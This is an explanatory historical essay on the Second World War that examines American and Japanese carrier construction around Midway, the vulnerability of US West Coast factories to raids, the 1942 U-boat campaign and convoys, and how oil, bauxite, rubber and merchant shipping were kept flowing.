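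The United States would have drawn level in commissioned carriers by the end of May 1943, but parity at sea would have taken longer because Bunker Hill, the sixth in the count, did not see combat until November. An essay quoted in a discussion-forum thread, *Japan wins Battle of Midway, U.S. settles with Japan*, puts parity in carriers and naval air power at about September 1943, and American carrier aircraft capacity at nearly twice Japan's by the middle of 1944. A forum is a weak source, but autumn 1943 is consistent with the carrier count.

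Counting Junyo and Hiyo, two converted ocean liners that Japan also used as fleet carriers, would delay parity in numbers until November. But the table leaves out the American light carriers, and an Essex carried about 90 aircraft while a large Japanese carrier carried 50 to 60. These differences probably outweigh the two liners. Further American losses would have mattered more, because new fleet carriers arrived roughly every two months and each additional ship sunk would have delayed parity by about that long.

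Japan would thus have had some fifteen months of clear superiority at sea. According to Wada's *Japanese Perspective of Total War*, its navy had already planned to attack Fiji, Samoa and New Caledonia in July 1942 and was preparing to attack Hawaii in October. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, historians of the battle, think the first plan was feasible, according to HistoryNet's summary of their argument. In their view, the Americans could not have landed on Guadalcanal that August, and Japan could have occupied islands across the supply line to Australia and perhaps even invaded Australia's northern coast. They rule out the capture of Hawaii because Oahu had a garrison of at least 100,000. Japanese planners thought 45,000 men might be enough to take the islands, but even that was ten times as many as Japan had ever landed from the sea at one time.

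Builders in Virginia, Massachusetts and New Jersey were working on all the carriers due in 1943, so the raid that Californians feared would not have reached those ships. The Panama Canal was more exposed, but closing it would have delayed the new carriers by only weeks as they sailed around South America.

HistoryNet objects that Parshall and Tully leave out politics. The Allies had agreed to defeat Germany first. In July 1942 the American service chiefs and the secretary of war, frustrated by British reluctance to invade France, proposed turning to the Pacific instead, and Roosevelt refused. A disaster at Midway would have made it much harder to refuse. Cox makes a similar argument. This is a good reason to call the battle important, since a turn to the Pacific might have made the war in Europe last longer and end differently. But that turn would have changed where the United States sent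 its weapons, and the supply would have kept growing either way.

Nimitz could take more risks because he knew new ships were coming. According to 19FortyFive, they would start to reach him in mid-1943 whether he won or lost at Midway.

### Japan's building programme

Japan had no such second fleet under construction. At the time of Midway, its yards were building only one large carrier designed as a carrier from the start, the Taiho. John Whitman, a retired American army officer who has written on the programme, compares Taiho with the American carrier Essex. The two ships were laid down within three months of each other. Essex took 20 months to complete and Taiho took 32, entering service in March 1944. An American submarine sank Taiho that June, in its first battle.

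On 30 June 1942, in response to the losses at Midway, the Japanese navy drew up a plan for five carriers of an improved Taiho design, two due in 1947 and three in 1948. The plan also included a series of smaller Unryu-class carriers, which the navy eventually set at 14. No yard ever began an improved Taiho. Six Unryus were launched and three entered service, all after the last big carrier battle of the war. Those three took 22 to 24 months each to build. American yards built three Essex-class carriers, laid down in the same part of 1942, in 14 to 20 months each, though these ships were about 60 per cent larger.

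Engines and escorts were both bottlenecks for Japan's new carriers. The Unryus used machinery designed for heavy cruisers, and when that ran short, builders gave two of them destroyer turbines, which produced a third less power. Whitman estimates that 14 new carriers needed about 30 new destroyers, as many as Japan commissioned in the entire war, and Japan needed those to replace losses.

Japan was also running short of trained men, though Midway contributed less to this than people often suppose. About 110 Japanese airmen died there, and most of the pilots survived to fight over the Solomon Islands, where Japan lost more than 1,000 aircraft. Midway also killed more than 700 aircraft technicians, who were hard to replace because Japan had relatively few mechanics. But Parshall and Tully, quoted in Remembered Sky's *1942*, consider the ships by far the worst material loss. In early 1943 the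 Japanese navy set out to triple its pilot training, but it was short of training aircraft and instructors and had to send many pilots into combat half trained.

Japan's shipyards were also fairly safe from air attack. Apart from one small raid in April 1942, American bombers did not reach the home islands until the middle of 1944. Japanese yards worked for two and a half years with little more interruption from the air than American ones, yet produced very few carriers. Being out of the enemy's reach was not enough, because Japan lacked the steel, engines and spare yards to build more, and American submarines made the shortage of materials worse.

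### A short war and a negotiated peace

Japanese leaders knew most of this before they attacked. American steel output was about ten times their own. By the figures Wada cites, Japan produced 7 per cent of the iron ore and oil it needed, and no bauxite or rubber. Its oil stocks would last about two years. Osami Nagano, the head of the naval staff, said it was impossible to plan the war after the third year.

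The plan they adopted on 15 November 1941 therefore aimed to make the United States negotiate, not to defeat it outright. Japan would seize South-East Asia and its raw materials and set up a defended zone that could supply itself. It would then force China to give in and, with German and Italian help, Britain as well. Without its main allies, the United States would lose the will to continue.

Japan's plan had some precedent. In 1904–05, Japan had fought Russia, a much larger country, and obtained a negotiated peace after a series of victories. *The Shock of the First World War*, a Japanese study, suggests that Japan's commanders may have had the war with Russia in mind. It was also not foolish to expect a British collapse in November 1941, when German armies were close to Moscow. But Japan had not coordinated the plan with Germany or Italy, and could do little to cause that collapse.

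Japan's plan depended on breaking the American will to fight because Japan could not destroy American factories. An enemy that can bomb or occupy factories can defeat even a country determined to fight on. Japan could sink ships and capture islands, and each success gained it time, but the United States used that time to build more carriers. The naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison, quoted by American Heritage, writes that Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the Japanese fleet, knew he had to destroy the Pacific Fleet before 1943, when American production would make it too late, and the dates in the ledger support this view.

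The one real hope for Japan's plan was that Americans would settle rather than fight for distant territory that mattered little to them. Wirtz (2026) argues in *Was the Battle of Midway Won or Lost?* that the attack on Pearl Harbor destroyed the political conditions for such a settlement. Warrior Maven suggests that Japan might have done better with its older plan, which was to let the American fleet cross the Pacific and wear it down on the way. That would have given Americans less reason for anger and more time to grow tired of the war, but the shipyards would have been just as safe, and the new carriers would still have begun to arrive in 1943.

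## How near did the enemy come to the factories?

For the first six months of the war, aircraft carriers gave Japan its one real chance to damage American industry. Much of the aircraft industry was near the Pacific. In December 1941, eight plants around Los Angeles built nearly half of American military aircraft and almost all of the heavy bombers, according to *The Continental Defense Commands After Pearl Harbor*, a chapter of the Army's official history. The bomber figure probably covers the whole coast, since Boeing built the B-17 in Seattle and Consolidated built the B-24 in San Diego. The Army had counted on Hawaii and the Pacific Fleet to keep an enemy away from these plants. Two days after Pearl Harbor, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told Roosevelt that the attack had left the West Coast unprotected.

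### Why a carrier raid would have been hard to stop

A carrier force can cover several hundred miles in a night and launch its aircraft at dawn, as the Japanese had done off Hawaii. To strike first, the defenders had to find the ships the day before, in a belt 700 to 1,100 miles offshore. Only the Army's heavy bombers and the Navy's patrol bombers could do this. In January 1942 the Fourth Air Force, which defended the coast, calculated that the search would take 342 planes, 162 from the Army and 180 from the Navy. Until June neither service usually had more than a tenth of its share, so there were usually at most about 34 aircraft to search the approaches to 1,300 miles of coast. When the war began, none of them carried radar that could detect a ship. Crews had to search by eye in daylight, over a sea known for fog, and a Japanese force might have come in behind one of the storm fronts that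 regularly cross the northern Pacific.

Raiders who got past the patrols would have met a thin defence near the shore. Goss (1948), in *Air Defense of the Western Hemisphere*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, counts 45 thoroughly modern fighters and ten heavy bombers on the entire coast in December 1941. By the middle of January the Fourth Air Force had 461 fighters, 239 of them ready for combat. In late May nearly half of its fighter pilots were still not qualified to fly their groups' planes. Robert Watson-Watt, a British radar expert who inspected the coast's radar stations in January, called the equipment "gravely unsuitable", partly because it searched slowly and could not measure an aircraft's height.

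A false report on 9 December, in which American fishing boats were mistaken for enemy ships, gives some idea of how a battle might have gone. The Navy passed on word of 34 enemy ships near Los Angeles, waiting for the fog to lift, and the Fourth Air Force ordered an attack. Fourteen bombers bound for the south-west Pacific happened to be in the area, but their gun turrets did not work, they had too little oxygen for high altitude, and they would have had few bombs and no fighter escort.

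In April 1942 the Army Air Forces admitted that "even a light enemy force should be successful" in attacking the two big bomber plants if only air defences protected them. They thought the best protection was that Japan was busy in South-East Asia and the south-west Pacific.

Even after Midway, the coast lacked the means to stop a raid far out at sea. On the evening of 2 December 1942 a Navy patrol yacht reported ten to twenty unidentified vessels about 500 miles off California. The War Department rushed in 61 heavy bombers, which were ready for action early the next afternoon. By then the Navy had recognised the vessels as an American convoy. The official history concludes that if the vessels had been carriers, they could have carried out a raid and escaped before the bombers were ready.

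### Shells, fires and landings

The actual attacks were much smaller. The table below covers enemy action against land targets in the continental United States, and draws on the Army's official history and *The Wartime Diversion of U.S. Navy Forces in Response to Public Demands* (Siegel 1989), a study for the Center for Naval Analyses.

| Date | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February 1942 | A Japanese submarine fires 13 shells at oil installations near Santa Barbara, California | About $500 of damage |
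| 13 and 17 June 1942 | U-boats land eight saboteurs on Long Island and in Florida | The FBI arrests all eight before they do any harm |
| 21 June 1942 | A Japanese submarine shells Fort Stevens, Oregon | Damaged insulation on one power line |
| September 1942 | A seaplane from a Japanese submarine twice drops fire bombs on Oregon forests | One small fire at most |
| November 1944 to April 1945 | Japan releases about 9,300 balloons carrying bombs | Six deaths and a power cut at one war plant |

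Japanese submarines had arrived well before the first of these attacks. About 17 December 1941, nine of them took up stations between the Canadian border and San Diego. They stayed for about a week and sank two tankers. They were also supposed to shell coastal cities on Christmas Eve, but fleet headquarters cancelled the plan. The reason given in Japanese records is severe American countermeasures, though Siegel notes that these were mainly training aircraft and fishing boats on patrol. The submarines also did less damage at sea because Japanese doctrine treated them as part of the battle fleet and allowed captains only one torpedo for a merchant ship.

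The submarine I-17 surfaced 2,500 yards off Ellwood, near Santa Barbara, five minutes into a radio address in which Roosevelt called the oceans "endless battlefields". Its crew fired for about twenty minutes, apparently at a gasoline plant. They missed the plant but damaged some pump equipment and a catwalk.

People in Los Angeles expected to be attacked next. Early on 25 February radar operators tracked an object coming in from the sea, then lost it near the coast. Soon after 3 a.m. gunners opened fire on a balloon over Santa Monica, and they went on to fire more than 1,400 rounds. Observers reported anything from one plane to several hundred, probably because they mistook shell bursts in the searchlights for aircraft. The Army concluded that one to five unidentified planes had been overhead, and the Navy that there had been none. Japan said after the war that it had sent none, and Goss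 suspects that weather balloons started the alarm. The only damage came from shell fragments and traffic accidents in the blackout, and at least one person died of heart failure.

The Oregon bombings grew out of a proposal by their pilot, Nobuo Fujita, to use submarine-launched seaplanes against the locks of the Panama Canal and against aircraft factories or naval bases around San Diego, San Francisco and Seattle. The naval staff instead sent him to bomb a forest, hoping that a large fire would cause panic. A small seaplane could not have wrecked an aircraft plant, but the proposal shows that the factories came up in Japanese planning.

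The ocean did less to prevent sabotage than any other form of attack. The German plan called for attacks on "targets of economic importance for the war" and efforts to stir up discontent. Each group brought explosives ashore, and the eight men had $150,000 in cash between them when the FBI arrested them. Kirkpatrick writes, correctly, that the authorities detected them almost as soon as they landed, but the defence was weaker than this suggests. A Coast Guardsman met the Long Island group on the beach, but because of a garbled report they got away, as did a U-boat that had been aground for hours. The FBI made its first arrests a week later. More landings might have done real damage, but U-boats were Germany's only practical way to deliver agents, and it needed them to sink merchant ships.

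### Balloons, rockets and a bomber for New York

Later in the war both enemies looked for ways to cross an ocean without a fleet. High winds could carry Japan's paper balloons over the Pacific in as little as four days, each with between 25 and 65 pounds of bombs. Siegel thinks perhaps a tenth of them arrived. That would mean about 30 tons of bombs at most in six months, roughly what a dozen heavy bombers could drop in one raid. Some balloons drifted as far as Michigan. American newspapers kept quiet about the balloons, and the Japanese, who knew of only one that had arrived, stopped launching them in April 1945. The six deaths occurred in May, when a woman and five children on a picnic in Oregon tried to take a bomb apart.

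On 10 March 1945, however, one of the 9,300 balloons Japan launched cut off power to the Hanford plant in Washington State, which was making plutonium for the atomic bomb. The hit was largely luck, but it makes Kirkpatrick's claim that Axis forces never interrupted American industry slightly too strong.

Germany had begun work on a transatlantic bomber before the United States entered the war. In May 1942 it chose a model that it hoped could fly from Brittany to New York and back, but technical problems and the demands of the Russian campaign delayed the work, and it gave up on a return flight in June 1944. That August the Germans were planning one-way flights, with submarines to pick up the crews. In September their engineers judged that they could fire a V-2 rocket from a barge 100 miles offshore, which a submarine would apparently have towed across the Atlantic. Germany carried out none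 of these plans. According to the official history, American air defences could not have stopped a rocket, so by the end of 1944 the Atlantic gave New York less protection against a single attack than it had in 1941. But a few rockets fired from towed barges would still have been very unlikely to stop a factory from producing.

### Why Japan sent no carriers

Distance and fuel were part of the reason. San Francisco is over 1,000 miles farther from Tokyo than Pearl Harbor. Without a base nearby, a raiding force would have had to bring tankers and refuel at sea, using Japan's limited oil. A damaged ship would have had to sail some 5,000 miles to a Japanese dockyard.

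Japan also had more urgent work for its carriers, which spent the early months of 1942 supporting operations around South-East Asia. In April, American bombers flying from the carrier Hornet raided Tokyo, and Washington expected revenge. Army intelligence thought Japan could spare at least three of eight carriers that had just returned, and in mid-May it predicted that raids on West Coast cities would be Japan's first priority. Siegel finds that Japanese planners cared more about preventing another attack on Tokyo. They wanted Midway and some of the Aleutians as lookout posts, and hoped to destroy the rest of the American fleet on the way. By 21 May, the US Navy's codebreakers had worked out the real targets and almost the exact timing.

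A Japanese victory at Midway might have put the West Coast in serious danger. After its defeat, Japan could still have raided California, but only by risking ships it needed to defend its conquests. With two of its six large carriers left, it had little reason to commit them to a single raid.

### What the precautions cost

The Army began sending reinforcements to the coast the day after Pearl Harbor. Nine more anti-aircraft regiments had arrived by 17 December. The Army also recalled an artillery unit that was 1,000 miles out to sea, bound for the Philippines. By early February 1942 the Western Defense Command had about 250,000 troops. Some 100,000 of them manned anti-aircraft guns and harbour defences, patrolled beaches and borders, or guarded installations against sabotage.

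A second rush came just before Midway. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, visited California in late May and found finished aircraft standing in rows outside the factories. He ordered them moved inland or spread out so that one bomb could not damage two. The Army raised its heavy bombers on the coast from 13 to 60 and its combat aircraft there from about 290 to about 550. It also briefly delayed the Eighth Air Force's move to Britain. By 24 June, only three heavy bombers remained on the coast.

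By then Army engineers had nearly finished camouflaging the aircraft plants. An imitation town covered 26 acres on the roof of Boeing's Plant 2 in Seattle. Barrage balloons, whose cables endangered low-flying aircraft, protected the factories in Los Angeles and San Diego.

In 1940 the government began planning several new aircraft factories at least 200 miles from any coast or national border, and civic leaders in Tulsa and Oklahoma City competed to attract one (Wikle 2017). The Martin bomber plant near Omaha came from the same policy, according to Nebraska Studies' *Arsenal for Democracy*. That far inland, a factory was safe from naval guns and very hard for carrier aircraft to reach. But the rule cannot have covered every new plant, because Ford's Willow Run was only about thirty miles from Canada. The inland plants also helped little in the months of greatest danger, when the Omaha plant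 was still half equipped and the industry depended on older factories near the sea.

Some precautions went well beyond the likely danger. Nearly nine tenths of the iron ore used in the United States passed through the locks at Sault Ste. Marie, between Lake Superior and Lake Huron. Army staff thought the Germans might just be able to bomb the locks from Norway or from ships in Hudson Bay. By the summer of 1942 about 7,000 American troops were guarding them, and Canada was setting up 266 observation posts in the Ontario wilderness. At the end of the year the War Department's planners admitted the garrison was too large. Sandbags and spare lock gates had already made a long stoppage unlikely, even after a successful attack. The planners kept the troops there until the following summer because they feared the political reaction to a cut.

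In mid-1943 the continental defence commands had 379,000 people, equivalent to about one in twenty of the Army at its eventual full size. Not all of these people were lost to the war overseas, because nearly a third belonged to two air forces that mainly trained crews for service there, and many of the gunners were too old or unfit to be sent abroad. Keeping forces at home had done more harm in the first half of 1942, when trained units and modern aircraft were scarce everywhere.

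By June 1943 the Army Air Forces thought the main danger from a small raid was that Congress and the press would demand a large part of the offensive forces for home defence. Roosevelt approved a policy of "calculated risk", and the Army began to cut its garrisons. In November one staff division argued that holding back enough troops to prevent nuisance raids would help the enemy more than the raids could. In December Marshall agreed to reduce the defence commands from about 165,000 to 65,000 by the middle of 1944.

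### Was the danger exaggerated?

According to the Army's official history, even small attacks could have caused extensive damage to vital installations, and successful nuisance raids might have had an "almost calamitous effect" on preparations for offensives overseas.

The British historian John A. Thompson has argued since 1992 that Americans have long exaggerated their vulnerability. In his autobiographical essay *The Shaping of a Perspective* (2020), he rejects the common view that the United States took on a global role in the 1940s because its own safety required it. *Another Look at the Downfall of “Fortress America”* (1992) includes an example of how far the fear could go. In June 1940 a newsreel man told Adolf Berle, an assistant secretary of state, that German agents already in the country could take it over. Berle wrote in his diary that the story had frightened him completely until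 the FBI looked into it.

Thompson developed the case in his 2015 book *A Sense of Power*, which he discusses with Leffler, Combs and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 15*. He argues that no enemy could have invaded across an ocean under modern conditions, and that the United States could have defeated or deterred any attack on its homeland without allies. Jerald Combs objects that in December 1941 it was less clear than Thompson claims that Germany would fail in Russia. Lloyd Gardner complains that Thompson judges the fears of the time with hindsight. James Lebovic points out that leaders and voters act on the danger they perceive, which may be very different from the real one.

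These objections matter more for explaining American policy than for judging how safe the factories were. On safety, Thompson is largely right about invasion and the official history is right about raids, at least until June 1942. The small amount of damage that Japanese submarines did is not enough to show how safe the factories were, because it depended on what Japan chose to send.

In December 1941 the eight Los Angeles plants were building somewhat under 1,200 aircraft a month. If a raid had closed all eight for three months, which is probably more than one raid could have done, the country would have lost, by a rough calculation, up to 3,600 aircraft, or 7 to 8 per cent of what it built in 1942. A raid on Seattle or San Diego would have reduced output by fewer planes but might have done more harm, because few other plants could yet build heavy bombers. The damage would have been extensive,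 but output would still have grown.

A raid would have been "calamitous" only if the public had then forced the Army to keep its best units at home. The administration tried to prepare people for a raid without promising them complete protection. In February 1942, after a U-boat shelled a refinery on the Caribbean island of Aruba, Roosevelt warned that enemy planes might bomb Detroit, which no German bomber could then have reached from Europe. Stimson, more realistically, told Americans to expect "occasional blows", because the Army would not break up its forces to guard every possible target.

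## Which supplies could the enemy still cut off?

American factories were out of reach of sustained bombing, but they still needed oil, ore and rubber, much of which came by sea. Before the war, ocean-going tankers carried about 95 per cent of the oil delivered to the north-eastern states, according to *The Big Inch*, an article by NIST, the American standards agency. Bauxite came by ship from the north coast of South America, and natural rubber from South-East Asia.

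### The U-boats off the coast

When Germany declared war in December 1941, Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded its U-boats, asked for twelve boats to send to the American coast. He got five for the first attack, and they began sinking ships in mid-January. Merchant ships there still sailed alone, many with their lights on. Coastal towns stayed lit too, partly because officials feared a blackout would hurt tourism. On the night of 18 January the captain of U-123 saw about twenty steamships off Cape Hatteras, North Carolina, and wrote in his diary that there should have been ten or twenty U-boats there instead of one. *The Campaign in American Waters*, a chapter of the British official naval history, finds that he sank three ships that night.

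The monthly figures below come from *Heavy Sinkings on East Coast of United States*, a chapter of the U.S. Navy's operations research report on anti-submarine warfare. Its "U.S. Strategic Area" included Canadian waters, the Caribbean and the approaches to Panama. Gross tons measure a ship's internal volume.

| Month of 1942 | Ships that submarines sank worldwide | Gross tons | Part of this in the U.S. Strategic Area |
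|---|---|---|---|
| January | 61 | 324,000 | – |
| February | 82 | 470,000 | about 90 per cent |
| March | 94 | 532,000 | – |
| April | 75 | 438,000 | – |
| May | 124 | 604,000 | 116 ships, 567,000 tons |
| June | 141 | 707,000 | about the same as in May |
| July | 94 | 472,000 | 230,000 tons |
| August | 108 | 544,000 | 84 ships, 407,000 tons |
| September | 99 | 496,000 | – |

The April figures are the nine-month total minus the other months. The worldwide columns include sinkings by Italian and Japanese submarines, but the Japanese sank only 76 of the 878 ships.

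Very few U-boats did this damage. The British history gives no more than about twelve working off the American coast at any one time. The Navy's report gives an average of 30 for the first half of the year, but for a much larger area. In May about four U-boats sank 41 ships in the Gulf of Mexico. About 75 ships were at sea in the Gulf on an average day, so at that rate a ship would have lasted less than two months.

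The Navy had few ships to stop the submarines. Rear Admiral Adolphus Andrews had 20 to guard 1,500 miles of coast from Maine to Florida, and none had a fully trained crew, according to Texas Eastern Transmission Corporation's *The Big Inch and Little Big Inch Pipelines* (2000). Most destroyers in the Atlantic were escorting troops and supplies to Britain. Cox notes in *Admiral Ernest J. King* (2017) that the Navy no longer had the hundreds of small submarine chasers it had built in the First World War.

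On 19 June 1942 General Marshall wrote to Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, that shipping losses off the Atlantic coast and in the Caribbean "now threaten our entire war effort". The National Park Service's *Torpedo Junction* quotes the letter. Marshall feared that another month or two of such losses would leave too few ships to carry men and planes to the critical fronts. He did not predict in the letter that the factories would stop.

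### Why convoys worked

The Navy began running convoys between Norfolk, Virginia, and Key West, Florida, on 14 May. Submarines sank 23,000 tons of shipping in Andrews's command that month, down from more than 150,000 in March. The U-boats moved on to the Gulf and the Caribbean, where ships still sailed alone, and losses there rose until the Navy extended the convoys in July.

Britain had for months been urging King to start convoys. On 19 March Admiral Dudley Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, told him that a convoy with a weak escort was better than none. King thought it was worse, because it would gather the targets together without protecting them. According to *Beating Drumbeat* (Miller, Jappert and Jackson, 2023), the coastal commanders he consulted also advised against convoys. A joint review that March found that the United States had only 122 of the 590 escort vessels it needed.

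The later loss rates in the Navy's report favour the British view:

| U.S. Strategic Area, 1942 | January–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Ships at sea on an average day | 600 | 600 |
| Share in convoy | 40 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Monthly loss rate, ships sailing alone | 20 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Monthly loss rate, ships in convoy | 4 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Average number of U-boats at sea | 30 | 50 |
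| Ships sunk per U-boat per month | 2.7 | 1.4 |

In the first half of the year, about 360 ships were sailing alone and 240 in convoy. The loss rates imply 72 sinkings a month in the first group and about 10 in the second, or 82 in all. From July to September, only 120 ships were sailing alone and 480 were in convoy, which implies about 40 and 29 sinkings a month, or 69 in all. Total losses fell even though many more U-boats had pushed up both loss rates. If the share in convoy had stayed at 40 per cent, the summer's loss rates would have meant about 133 sinkings a month instead of 69.

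Part of the reason is that a submarine has to find its targets. It can see a group of thirty ships from only slightly farther away than a single ship, so grouping ships into convoys leaves most of the sea empty. A U-boat that found a convoy had to get past the escorts, and even slight damage might keep it from getting home across the Atlantic. Aircraft also forced U-boats to dive, and underwater they were too slow to keep up with most convoys. U-boat losses in the area rose from between one and two a month in the first half of the year to more than four a month in the summer.

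Comparing losses among ships in convoy and ships sailing alone is an imperfect test of convoying. Many of the convoyed ships in the first half of the year were crossing the North Atlantic, which the U-boats had largely left for easier targets near the coast. The defences also improved in other ways, with the number of American anti-submarine vessels in the area rising from 68 to 134 between April and July and the number of aircraft from 350 to 580. Still, the coastal convoys lost few ships. From May to September about 1,800 ships a month sailed in them and U-boats sank about 12 a month, less than 1 per cent per trip.

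These convoys were properly escorted. Britain lent 24 armed trawlers and 10 corvettes, and longer gaps between Atlantic convoys freed two more escort groups. Their success therefore does not prove that the weakly escorted convoys King rejected in March would have worked. His decision still looks harmful, because with a monthly loss rate of 20 per cent, weak convoys could hardly have done much worse.

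### Why the published totals differ

Accounts of the campaign give totals of 397, 585 and 609 ships. The National Park Service's figure of 397 covers January to June 1942 in waters under American protection. The opening of its article seems to place all of them near North Carolina's Outer Banks, but the text later puts the number lost off North Carolina at just over 80.

The monthly table in *Appendix O* of the British official history shows that all submarines sank 585 ships, of 3,080,934 tons, worldwide from January to June. Miller and colleagues mistakenly give the same figures for sinkings by German submarines in American waters. For the same six months, the averages in the Navy's report imply about 490 ships sunk in the whole U.S. Strategic Area. So 397, 490 and 585 are probably all reasonable counts, each covering a larger part of the ocean than the one before.

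The figure of 609 ships usually covers January to August 1942, but Cox applies a rounded version, more than 600, to the whole year. The Navy's report gives an average of 71 ships a month in its area from January to September, or about 640 in all. A total of just over 600 therefore fits eight or nine months and is probably too low for twelve.

Counts of the U-boats lost differ for the same reasons. Miller and colleagues say six, and Cox says about 22. The Navy's report lists eight lost in its area by the end of June. Two of those were lost off Canada, and excluding them may be how others arrived at six. The report counts seven more in July and 21 by the end of September.

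### Oil for the East Coast

Published figures for oil mix total petroleum use with crude oil shipments from Texas. In 1941 the 17 eastern states used about 1.4 million barrels a day of petroleum of all kinds, including gasoline and heating oil. Eastern refineries took about 300,000 barrels a day of crude oil from Texas. NIST compares the refinery figure with 140,000 barrels a day brought by trains and barges, and concludes that trains and barges could replace less than half of what the tankers had carried. But 140,000 was the railways' figure for October 1941, before any U-boat had attacked the coast. A year later the railways were carrying more than five times as much.

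The next table covers petroleum of all kinds. It combines the Texas Eastern history with figures from the magazine Financial History (2020).

| Date | Barrels a day by tanker | Barrels a day by rail |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1941 | up to 1,400,000 | 5,000 |
| October 1941 | – | 140,000 |
| January 1942 | more than 1,200,000 | 98,000 |
| October 1942 | 100,000 | almost 800,000 |
| July 1943 | – | 1,000,000 |

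Oil deliveries by tanker fell by more than 90 per cent between January and October 1942, but deliveries by tanker and rail together fell by only about 30 per cent.

The U-boats deprived the East Coast of far more oil by making the coastal route too dangerous to use than by sinking cargoes. The Allied tanker fleet shrank by about a tenth in the first nine months of 1942, a serious loss but far too small to explain the fall of nine tenths. In March the oil industry calculated that nearly a third of the tankers on the coast would be gone by the end of the year if losses continued at the same rate. At the end of April King forbade tankers to sail north of the Florida straits, and the surviving ships increasingly carried oil from the East Coast to Europe.

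The railways could take over so quickly partly because they had already practised. In the spring of 1941 Britain asked to borrow 80 American tankers, and oil companies started sending oil east by train to make up the difference. In 1942 the government made competing companies pool their tank cars and terminals and gave oil trains priority on the tracks. Pees (2004) says in *WW II*, a history of the tank car, that 74,000 of the country's 115,000 cars were eventually used on the East Coast run. At about 210 barrels a car, delivering a million barrels a day took some 4,800 full cars.

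A pipeline was the more lasting solution. Harold Ickes, the secretary of the interior, had told Roosevelt in July 1940 that a pipeline from Texas might not pay in peacetime but might be absolutely necessary in an emergency. The government did not allot steel for it until two years later. The finished pipeline, known as the Big Inch, was 24 inches across and about 1,250 miles long.

| Date | Stage |
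|---|---|
| 10 June 1942 | The War Production Board allots steel for the first section |
| 3 August 1942 | Crews begin laying pipe |
| 13 February 1943 | Oil from Texas reaches Norris City, Illinois, and continues east by rail |
| 15 August 1943 | Oil reaches the Philadelphia refineries |
| 11 October 1943 | Oil reaches the refineries at Linden, New Jersey |
| March 1944 | A second line, the Little Big Inch, starts carrying gasoline and other refined products |

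At full capacity the Big Inch carried just over 300,000 barrels of crude oil a day, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Power Years*. That was about what eastern refineries had taken from Texas before the war. The second line added 175,000 barrels a day of refined products.

Trains had made up most of the oil shortage of 1942 by the time the Big Inch pipeline's oil reached the coast, about a year after the U-boats had left. The saying that the war "was won by an Inch", which NIST repeats, therefore gives the pipeline too much credit for ending that shortage. The pipeline mattered later, when the armies preparing to invade France needed enormous amounts of fuel and tankers could load it in New York instead of Texas.

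Civilians bore much of the shortage. Gasoline rationing began in the eastern states in May 1942, and Ickes warned twice that the pipeline would not end it, because the armed forces and war industry came first. The forces' joint petroleum board said in November 1945 that a lack of oil had never delayed an operation. The board was judging a system it had helped to run, but munitions output also rose steadily through 1942, so it is unlikely that many war plants were short of oil for long.

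### Bauxite and rubber

Trains and pipelines could replace tankers because the oil was in Texas, but bauxite from South America had to come by sea. The ships carrying it passed Trinidad, where traffic to and from the South Atlantic also converged. In September 1942 submarines sank ten bauxite ships around the island. Eastbound convoys from Trinidad were escorted only part of the way because the Navy lacked ships and aircraft with enough range. The U-boats waited beyond the point where the escorts turned back. British and American bombers reinforced the island, and the number of U-boats there began to fall after September.

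Aluminium production kept rising until October 1943 despite the losses, and the United States mined much more of its own lower-grade bauxite in Arkansas during the war. But ten ships in a month was a heavy loss for a single trade, and a longer campaign against bauxite might have harmed aircraft production more than the same number of sinkings elsewhere. Dönitz instead aimed to sink as much shipping as possible as quickly as possible, according to his memoirs, which Miller and colleagues quote. His captains preferred tankers and large freighters, but the campaign moved to wherever defences were weakest and did not target the supplies American factories needed.

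Escorts could do nothing about rubber, because Japan had occupied most of the plantations. The United States had a stockpile, and had to make it last until it could produce a substitute. Synthetic rubber output grew roughly as follows:

| Year | Synthetic rubber made in the United States, long tons |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 8,000 |
| 1942 | 22,000 |
| 1943 | 230,000 |
| 1944 | 750,000 |

The United States used between 700,000 and 800,000 tons of rubber in 1941. Synthetic production covered about 3 per cent of that amount in 1942 and did not reach it until 1944. For two years the war effort ran largely on the stockpile and on rubber that civilians could do without.

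Tyres were the obvious place to save rubber. In a 1942 letter supporting nationwide gasoline rationing, Leon Henderson of the price-control office warned that four fifths of the country's cars would be off the road within two years if people kept driving as they were, according to a newspaper report reposted in *America at war!*. Rationing saved gasoline in the east, but in states with plenty of oil its main purpose was to save tyres. In June 1942 the government also appealed for scrap rubber, and filling stations collected old tyres, garden hoses and hot-water bottles.

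Senator Guy Gillette accused oil companies of "hogging" the synthetic rubber programme and proposed a separate agency to make rubber from farm and forest products. Oil and these products both came from inside the United States, so once the plants were running, submarines could not interfere with their main supplies. Existing railways could already carry oil in 1942, but synthetic rubber required a new industry, and building the plants took until 1943.

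### Ships built and ships sunk

Replacing ships was another way to keep supplies moving, and American yards had started early. In 1936 the country had ten yards able to build large ocean-going merchant ships. By Pearl Harbor, a government programme had roughly doubled its capacity, partly through seven new emergency yards, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress 1943* (1943). Soon after, the target for 1942 and 1943 rose from 12 million to 18 million deadweight tons, a measure of how much ships can carry. Liberty ships, plain cargo vessels of a standard design, made up much of this tonnage. By the summer of 1942, Miller and colleagues write, American yards could build one in 90 days.

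The Navy's report gives monthly averages for the Allied and neutral fleets in three periods. The figures for the later two come from the chapters *Large Wolf Packs Battle North Atlantic Convoys* and *Aircraft Defeat U-Boats Attempted Come-Back*, which follow the chapter on the American coast.

| Period | Gross tons lost per month, all causes | Gross tons built per month | Fleet at the end, million gross tons |
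|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 1942 | 700,000 | 515,000 | 31.6 |
| October 1942–June 1943 | 491,000 | 1,026,000 | 36.5 |
| July 1943–May 1944 | 184,000 | 1,160,000 | 47.5 |

German naval staff had estimated that sinking 700,000 tons of shipping a month would soon defeat Britain. Allied and neutral losses from all causes averaged exactly that for nine months in 1942, but Britain was not defeated. New ships replaced nearly three quarters of the lost tonnage. American yards accounted for most of the increase in shipbuilding, raising their monthly output from less than 100,000 tons in January to almost 700,000 in September.

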